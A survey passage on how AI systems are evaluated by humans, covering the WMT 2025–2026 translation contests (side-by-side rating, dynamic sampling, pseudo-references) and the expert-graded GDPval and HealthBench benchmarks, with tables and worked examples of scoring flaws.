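| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 9.7 | 1.9 | 0.802 |
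| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 14.1 | 1.3 | 0.786 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 1.5 | 0.813 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 8.4 | 1.6 | 0.797 |

Stability here is how closely a ranking from part of the data matches the ranking from all of it, with 1 for a perfect match. Showing three translations took 31% less time than showing one, and brought two raters' scores closer together. Zouhar and colleagues therefore recommend showing three. Two raters said they could manage two translations at once, three said three, and one said four.

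Some of the time saved comes from reading the source once for several translations. But raters also marked fewer errors when they saw more than one translation. Zouhar and colleagues had expected a mistake in one version to help raters find mistakes in the others, but the lower counts don't support that. Raters may have found fewer errors, or they may have stopped marking trivial ones after seeing that every version had some. Individual raters also didn't become more consistent with three translations on the screen. Their scores for repeated items differed by 10.5 points on average, compared with 9.7 when they saw one.

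Even the best figure for two raters, 17 points, is nearly as large as the 18.7-point gap between the best and worst translations in that condition. A single score is therefore weak evidence about a system, and the ranking depends on averaging many scores.

Speech researchers had found that listeners score a voice lower when they hear it among stronger ones. Zouhar and colleagues tested for the same effect in translation by comparing a translation's scores beside stronger and weaker neighbours. They estimated the average penalty for a strong neighbour at half a point. With three translations on screen, the penalty was 0.6 points when measured by the best neighbour and 1.4 when measured by the neighbours' average. Relative to the scale, this is far less than the full point out of five that a voice could lose, perhaps because raters had a source text and written bands to judge against. But the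 two leading systems were only 0.6 points apart, so even a small penalty could affect their order. Choosing neighbours at random spreads the penalty across systems. A translation's position on the screen made very little difference.

### The display also changed the ranking

The larger experiment used the same translations and rater pool throughout, but the average scores depended on how many translations raters saw. The table shows the five highest-scoring systems and the lowest-scoring one.

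| Translations shown | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Algharb | Human | Claude 4 | Command A | Laniqo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.4 | 80.1 | 75.5 | 76.1 | 76.5 | 58.0 |
| 2 | 85.4 | 86.2 | 81.2 | 81.2 | 82.2 | 68.7 |
| 3 | 83.2 | 82.6 | 81.3 | 78.9 | 78.1 | 64.5 |
| 4 | 82.5 | 82.4 | 81.1 | 78.4 | 78.2 | 66.0 |

The human translation came fifth when raters saw one translation at a time and third when they saw three or four. Its score rose 5.8 points when raters saw three translations instead of one, while Gemini's rose 2.8 and Command A's rose 1.6. Seeing other versions may have helped raters accept a freer translation that looked wrong on its own. But the human translation was only a point behind third place when shown alone, so chance could also explain the change in rank. No rater saw the same document in two conditions, so differences between raters could have contributed too.

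Across all ten translations, scores rose by an average of four points between one and three shown. An evaluator might hope to correct for this by linking the two sets of scores. A straight line through the results for Gemini and Laniqo gives

score with three shown = 64.5 + 0.83 × (score with one shown − 58.0)

This conversion predicts 79.1 for the human translation and 79.9 for Command A. The actual scores were 81.3 and 78.1, so it puts the two in the wrong order. Errors of two points are to be expected with 97 passages, but they are as large as many of the differences a contest has to measure.

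Comparing this experiment with the official 2025 ranking for English to Japanese is harder still. The translations came from the same contest, but Zouhar and colleagues used a small sample of the texts, hired their own raters, rewrote the guidelines and changed the display. Any of these differences could explain why a translation moves up or down between the two rankings. Rating the same passages under both protocols, with raters from one group randomly assigned to each, would separate the effect of the protocol from the effects of the other differences.

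### More ratings for the leading systems

WMT (2026) announced that raters would compare translations side by side in the 2026 human evaluation. They would rate every system except obviously broken ones, whereas the organisers had previously used automatic scores to decide which systems to leave out. Weaker systems would gradually get fewer ratings. The organisers also dropped the preliminary automatic ranking. Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists their findings paper with the subtitle "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale".

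The method for distributing the ratings is called dynamic sampling. Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, argue that evaluators waste money when they keep rating systems that are clearly out of contention. In one version, all systems first get a few ratings, which produce a provisional ranking. From then on, the chance that a system gets the next rating is proportional to 1 divided by its current rank:

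share of ratings at rank r = (1/r) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

The example below divides 500 ratings among four systems. It assumes that each system's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and that the ranking doesn't change.

| Rank | Equal ratings | Standard error | Ratings by rank | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 125 | 1.8 | 240 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 125 | 1.8 | 120 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 125 | 1.8 | 80 | 2.2 |
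| 4 | 125 | 1.8 | 60 | 2.6 |

The standard error of the difference between the top two systems falls from 2.5 points to 2.2, but for the bottom two it rises from 2.5 to 3.4. For the same total cost, the evaluator learns more about which system is best and less about the order of the others.

Zouhar and colleagues proved that this rule is optimal if the importance of ranking a system correctly falls with the square of its rank and every system's scores vary equally. Real scores don't vary equally, so the researchers also ran simulations with 290,000 ratings from 37 WMT evaluations between 2023 and 2025. They measured how well rankings from part of the data matched the ranking from all of it, giving more weight to the top places. The match averaged 0.951 with sampling by rank and 0.924 with equal sampling, where 1 is a perfect match.

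Unequal sampling creates a new problem, because systems no longer have scores for the same texts. Suppose system A scores 60 on a hard text and 80 on an easy one, while system B has a rating only for the hard text, where it scores 62. A's average is 70 and B's is 62, although B did better on the only text they share. Zouhar and colleagues estimate the missing ratings with a simple formula:

score = quality of the system + difficulty of the text + chance

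Judging by A's scores, systems score 20 points higher on the easy text than on the hard one. B's missing score is therefore estimated at 62 + 20 = 82, and its average at 71 + 1 = 72, two points above A's. The formula assumes that a text is equally hard for every system, so the estimate would be misleading if B were unusually good at the kind of text it had translated.

The simulations used existing ratings, so they could not show how raters respond to the sampling. Zouhar and colleagues acknowledge that raters may become stricter as weak systems appear less often and the translations they see get better. This risk could be greater when dynamic sampling is combined with side-by-side display, because the systems on a screen are then no longer a fair mix. A leading system that gets most of its ratings late in the contest will usually appear beside other strong systems, while a weak system gets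 more of its ratings early, beside weaker ones. The penalty that random neighbours were supposed to even out would then affect the leading systems more. The effect is probably small, since the average penalty was only half a point, but many of the gaps between leading systems are also small.

### Following instructions

The 2026 contest also included instructions with each text, and WMT (2026) told teams that raters would treat a failure to follow them as an error. A translation with the right meaning could therefore lose points for addressing a customer too casually. The instructions might call for formal language, give a glossary, or require a system to translate a web page without breaking its code. They might also ask it to preserve the writer's tone, including stretched words such as "yuhuuuuuu".

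The new criterion reflects how people use language models, which can adapt a translation to a request. It also lets raters distinguish between systems that rarely make ordinary mistakes. But a system built only to translate may now score lower than it would have in 2025, even if its translations are no worse.

According to Kanojia and colleagues, 2,706 of the 3,277 documents in the 16 language pairs they worked on also came with a video or a screenshot, and raters judged the translations against these as well as the text. A system that faithfully translated a wrong word in an automatic transcript could therefore lose points, while one that used the video could avoid the mistake.

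### A contest with few human translations

Raters at WMT no longer need a human translation for comparison, because professionals can judge outputs against the source text. In 2026 the organisers encouraged translators to translate by correcting machine output, and planned no human translations for many languages. Of the 16 language pairs that Kanojia and colleagues studied, ten had neither a human translation nor a human-corrected machine translation.

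A corrected machine translation may keep the machine's wording wherever nothing is clearly wrong, so comparing systems with it can't show how they would fare against a person translating from scratch. If there is no human translation, raters can still identify the best system, but they can't tell whether it translates as well as a person.

Kanojia and colleagues built pseudo-references to replace reference translations when using automatic metrics. Seven language models translated each document, some of them with several different prompts. Three metrics scored the translations without a reference, and a program chose one translation per document. GPT-5.5 could then repair weak choices.

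The metrics gave high scores to fluent text even when it was in the wrong language. An early version of the program chose 154 documents that appeared to be in the wrong language, including 54 of the 198 that should have been in Kazakh. Nearly all of those 54 were in Russian. Nine of the 154 were false alarms because the checking software mistook Indonesian for Malay. The researchers solved the wrong-language problem by subtracting points from any translation that a language detector flagged.

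They then entered the pseudo-references in the contest as if they came from a competing system. When the program had chosen a translation by one of the leading general models, human raters scored it within two ESA points of the strongest systems. When it had chosen one by a smaller model built for translation, the score was 14 to 17 points lower. The program selected these much worse translations because the metrics that guided it could not detect the difference in quality.

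The pseudo-references still worked quite well for ranking systems. Kanojia and colleagues used chrF, a metric that counts shared strings of characters, to rank 30 systems on 1,363 passages that also had a human translation from scratch. They compared the chrF rankings with the human ranking using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.83 with the pseudo-references and 0.82 with the human translations. Over all 16 language pairs, most without a human translation, tau was 0.63 with the pseudo-references.

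GPT-5.5 had the highest chrF score of all the systems but came eighth in the human evaluation. It had supplied 23% of the pseudo-references, so its chrF score partly reflected similarity to its own output. Machine-made references favour the systems that contributed to them, a bias that human translations written from scratch avoid.

### Comparing 2026 with earlier years

Nearly every part of the protocol changed between 2024 and 2026:

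| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | Not selected for difficulty | Hardest news, speech and social posts | Instructions with every text |
| Translations on the screen | One | One | Several |
| Distribution of ratings | Even | Even | More for leading systems |
| Human translations | In the top group in 7 of 11 pairs | In the top group in 6 of 15 pairs | None in many pairs |

Scores from different years can therefore look comparable when they aren't. In the English-to-Japanese experiment with three translations shown, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 83.2. In the 2026 contest, its successor Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 82.8 and 82.5 on two groups of passages that Kanojia and colleagues examined. Both sets of scores come from contrastive ESA, on a scale of 0 to 100, but the languages, texts and instructions differed, so the scores can't show whether Gemini improved.

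Broader conclusions carry over better. Kanojia and colleagues used the 2025 human ratings to decide which automatic metric to trust in 2026, but not as target scores for the new texts. In their view, earlier judgements transfer "as decisions, not as absolute values". Even this choice of metric needs care, because their calibration covered only seven of the 16 language pairs and none of the pairs where translations were most often in the wrong language.

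Kocmi and colleagues have published the 2025 texts, translations and ratings, so researchers can still link the two years. They could mix some of the 2025 translations with new systems' translations of the same texts and have one group of raters score them all under the 2026 rules. As in earlier attempts to measure progress, the new systems may have seen the old texts in training. The older translations would also probably rank low, so dynamic sampling would give them few ratings. Their scores would then be the least precise in the test, although the comparison between years would depend on them. To make that comparison, an evaluator would have to reserve a fixed number of ratings for the old translations, however low they ranked.

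## Expert grading of professional work, 2025–2026

Models now produce financial reports, engineering drawings and patient notes that take a professional hours to make, and people outside the profession often can't tell whether the work is right. OpenAI published two tests in 2025 that rely on experts in different ways. In GDPval, experts compare a model's work with work by someone in their own occupation. In HealthBench, physicians write down in advance what a good answer should contain.

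### GDPval's tasks and raters

For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. In each, they chose the occupations with the highest total wages among those whose work is at least 60% digital. This gave them 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and film editors. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and each task went through at least three reviews.

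A task in *GDPval* consists of a request, often with reference files, and the finished product that a professional made. In an example from a conference poster, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to turn notes and screenshots into a branded PDF guide to reservations. The average task takes a professional about seven hours. The requests are more complete than many real ones. When the researchers cut them to an average of 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it had trouble working out the missing context.

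Other professionals then rated the models' work on 220 of the tasks. Each rater saw the request, the reference files and two or more unlabeled products, ranked the products and explained the ranking in writing. A comparison took over an hour on average, and a rater's first comparison on a task took 109 minutes. Each model produced three outputs per task, and each output received three ratings, for a total of 1,980 comparisons, or about 2,000 hours of professional work, per model.

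Raters could sometimes guess which work came from a model. The researchers removed model names from the filenames but did not edit the content. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

Raters judged both substance and appearance. Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons, the best result in the original study, and did especially well on layout. GPT-5 was more accurate but lost many comparisons because of its formatting. More than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. A prompt telling it to check its pages removed the squares and raised its win rate by five percentage points. A client would care about the squares too, so they belong in the score, but the researchers learned that formatting was the problem from the raters' written explanations, since the win rate alone can't show it.

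### How often the experts agreed

Patwardhan and colleagues gave each verdict a value H: 1 if the rater preferred the model's work, 0 if the rater preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. They measured agreement between two raters as

agreement = average of (1 − |H₁ − H₂|)

Two experts agreed 71% of the time on this measure. An automatic judge based on GPT-5 agreed with an expert 66% of the time. The judge agreed with experts less often on work by strong OpenAI models, perhaps because models tend to favour their own output. The judge also could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, and the researchers still recommend human experts for grading.

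Unlike kappa, this measure doesn't correct for chance. GPT-5 had a win rate of 39%. If there were no ties, two raters who chose independently at that rate would agree 52% of the time. For GPT-4o, which won 12.5%, they would agree 78% of the time. The researchers found that raters agreed most on weaker models and attributed this to those models' work being easier to tell from a professional's, but chance probably accounts for some of the difference. Agreement should rise again as models approach a 100% win rate, even if raters don't become more reliable.

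The researchers also showed other experts a sample of the comparisons GPT-5 had lost. In 23% of the new ratings, the expert thought GPT-5's work was better. The most common verdict was that its work was acceptable but weaker than the human's. About 29% of the ratings called it bad or catastrophic, and roughly 3% called it catastrophic, a label for failures such as a wrong diagnosis. A loss can therefore range from a missing detail to a danger to the user. The check covered only losses, so it can't show how many wins other experts would have reversed or how many winning products contained a serious mistake.

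This matters for the study's estimate of how much time a model saves. It assumes that a professional tries the model once, reviews the result and redoes the whole task if the model's work is worse than a human's:

expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × professional's time

GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes per task, while a professional needed 404. With a review time of 109 minutes, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. GPT-5 worked 90 times faster than a professional, but using it this way would make the professional only 1.12 times faster. The formula underestimates the savings when a losing output was good enough to use, and overestimates them when the reviewer missed mistakes in a winning output.

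### When models win most comparisons

Scores rose quickly after the original study. In December 2025 Arora (2025), in *GDPVAL*, discussed a result of 70.9%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gave these scores in April:

| Model | Wins or ties against professionals |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 82.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

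These scores count ties in the model's favour. Epoch AI notes that GDPval's public leaderboard also reports a separate win rate.

The top five scores are within five points of one another. Both Pro versions scored slightly below the ordinary versions, although they did better on a test of web research. If the scores come from the 220 public tasks, a score of 85% has a standard error of up to 2.4 points, so the order at the top may be due to chance. Two models with identical scores could still differ in quality, since both might beat the professionals on 85% of tasks while one beats the other in 80% of direct comparisons.

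Because raters disagree, even a model whose work was always better would probably score below 100%. If each rater independently picked the worse product with probability e, two raters would agree with probability (1 − e)² + e², which is 71% when e is about 18%. Such a model would then win only 82% of the time. GPT-5.5 has already scored higher than that, so the assumption is too simple. Ties count in its favour, and raters probably make fewer mistakes when one product is clearly better. Rater error still makes it hard to tell how much of GPT-5.5's remaining 15% reflects poor work.

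Patwardhan and colleagues expected GDPval to have no upper limit, because evaluators could replace the human work with output from increasingly strong models. Artificial Analysis, a testing company, runs a version called GDPval-AA that compares models with each other and converts the results into Arena-style ratings. At first Gemini 3 Pro was the only judge, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. Systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2* reports that a panel of three models replaced it in June 2026, and that the company adjusted the scale so that the professionals' work scored about 1,000 points.

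OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), published in July, listed these ratings instead of a win rate against professionals. GPT-5.5 had 1,494 points, 494 more than the professionals. By the usual formula, that lead means it would win 94% of comparisons with them, well above its 84.9% in April, which counted ties as well as wins. The model judges may rate AI work more highly than human judges do. The rating also depends partly on results against other models, and GPT-5.5 may have had different tools in the two tests.

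Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* has since changed the scale again, fixing a model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1,600 points. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1,866, and the next two models are within ten points. This version can keep ranking new models, but neither its judges nor its fixed point is human, so its ratings no longer directly show how models compare with professionals.

Evaluators can also switch to harder tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, includes no GDPval score, but it does include a score of 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional workflows. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher in November, according to Rojas (2026) in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, think it is a mistake to choose tasks by their share of the economy, as GDPval does. Their test covers fields where they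 expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design and cybersecurity, and omits government and real estate. The top score on it in early November was only 12%. Models therefore have plenty of room to improve on the test, but it reveals less about the ordinary office work that GDPval was designed to represent.

### HealthBench: a rubric for every conversation

For HealthBench, OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries to create 5,000 medical conversations in 49 languages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Doctors wrote a separate rubric for each conversation and gave some criteria more points than others. The benchmark uses a language model, GPT-4.1, to check which criteria an answer meets, as ashyadav (2025) explains in *OpenAI Healthbench*.

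This invented example shows how such a rubric can work. A user asks whether her father, who takes the blood thinner warfarin, can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. The chatbot replies that ibuprofen is safe if he takes it with food, that paracetamol would also help, and that she can ask a pharmacist if she is unsure.

| Criterion | Points available | Met? | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that the combination can cause serious bleeding | 8 | no | 0 |
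| Lists signs of bleeding to watch for | 5 | no | 0 |
| Suggests paracetamol instead | 4 | yes | 4 |
| Recommends asking a doctor or pharmacist | 3 | yes | 3 |
| Says that the combination is safe | −6 | yes | −6 |
| Total | 20 | | 1 |

The table shows why the dangerous answer scores 1 out of 20, or 5%. Without the last criterion, it would have scored 35%.

Suppose another chatbot gives the warning, lists the signs of bleeding, suggests paracetamol and recommends a pharmacist, but also tells the father to take two paracetamol tablets every hour. That would be a dangerous overdose, yet the answer scores 100% because nobody included a criterion about the dose. A doctor comparing it with a plain, correct answer would reject it.

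Rubrics can also reward length, since a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. This complicates OpenAI's claim that its models outperform doctors on HealthBench, because a busy doctor may leave out advice that a chatbot includes. OpenAI adjusted for length in its September results for the test's successor.

### Criteria that physicians agree on

One part of HealthBench, called Consensus, uses only criteria that at least two physicians have validated. Another, called Hard, has 1,000 difficult conversations. OpenAI published these percentages for some of its older models:

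| Model | All of HealthBench | Hard | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0 | 0.0 | 88.7 |
| o1 | 41.8 | 7.9 | 91.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 42.5 | 10.8 | 82.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 57.6 | 30.0 | 90.0 |
| o3 | 59.8 | 31.6 | 92.8 |

GPT-4o and o3 are almost 28 points apart on the full test but only about four points apart on Consensus. The criteria that physicians agree on may describe basic good practice that most models already follow. The choice of criteria can also reverse a result, as when gpt-oss-20b beats GPT-4o by more than ten points on the full test but loses by six on Consensus. An evaluator who keeps only the criteria that experts agree on has more reason to trust each one, but the test may become much worse at separating models.

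Averages can also hide unreliable behaviour. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that the best models' average scores doubled within a year, but that scores fell by a third in the worst case. Emergencies were among the weak points.

In 2026 OpenAI released a successor, *HealthBench Professional*, based on tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT, such as advising on a patient's care or helping with documents. At least three physicians worked on the rubric for each conversation and revised it over three phases. This should remove some idiosyncratic criteria, but the final score doesn't show where the physicians disagreed, whereas GDPval's separate ratings do.

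OpenAI chose conversations that were difficult for its own models at the time. This leaves room for improvement, but some of those models' failures were probably due to chance. The same models might score higher on a second attempt, so part of a successor's gain may not be real progress. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 63.4%, compared with 60.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for Claude Fable 5.

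### Mistakes in polished work

An expert who spends an hour or two grading work that took seven hours to make can't check every figure. Suppose a model's reports always look better than a professional's, but 30% of them contain a serious calculation error. If raters always find these errors, the model wins 70% of comparisons. If they find them only half the time, it wins 85%. A higher win rate can therefore come from better work or from errors that are harder to spot.

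Experts miss errors even in short texts, as professional translators found when they reviewed their own marks. Evaluators could measure how often experts miss errors in longer work by planting known errors in some of the products, much as direct assessment used damaged translations to test crowd workers.

The same test could show whether AI help makes raters better. A model can recalculate a spreadsheet in minutes, which leaves the expert more time for judgement. But it may overlook the same mistakes as the model that did the work, and an expert who trusts it may stop checking for them. OpenAI used models to screen GDPval's tasks for problems before the human reviews, and told the experts to treat the results as suggestions. To test such help in grading, an evaluator could give half the raters an AI assistant, then compare how many planted errors each group finds and how often each reports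 errors that aren't there.

A rubric can make some hidden errors easier to catch. If an expert works out the correct total in advance and makes it a criterion, every later rater or automatic judge only has to compare the answer with it. GDP.pdf, a test based on long documents, uses 1,275 such criteria for 100 tasks, and a model gets credit for a task only if it meets all of that task's criteria (Artificial Analysis, 2026). With 13 criteria per task, a model that met each one 91% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only 29% of tasks. This strict rule delays the point at which models score near the maximum, but it also magnifies grading mistakes. If the judge wrongly failed 2% of criteria, a flawless answer would fail 23% of the time.

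### Using comparisons to improve a rubric

Expert comparisons are hard to keep up to date because each new model needs another 2,000 hours of work under GDPval's original design. HealthBench's physicians wrote their rubrics once, and GPT-4.1 can use them to grade any number of new models. But GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, so physicians would need to check its grades on newer models' answers, for the same reason that GenEval's judge needed checking.

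Some newer tests combine the two formats. One is AA-Briefcase, a 91-task test described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Its ratings combine rubric-based scores for completing the task with comparisons of analysis and presentation. AA-Briefcase makes up 15% of version 5.0 of the company's main index, while the company reports GDPval-AA separately.

An evaluator could also use a few expert comparisons to find gaps in a rubric. If experts prefer a lower-scoring answer to one with full marks, their written reasons may point to a missing criterion, such as the paracetamol dose.
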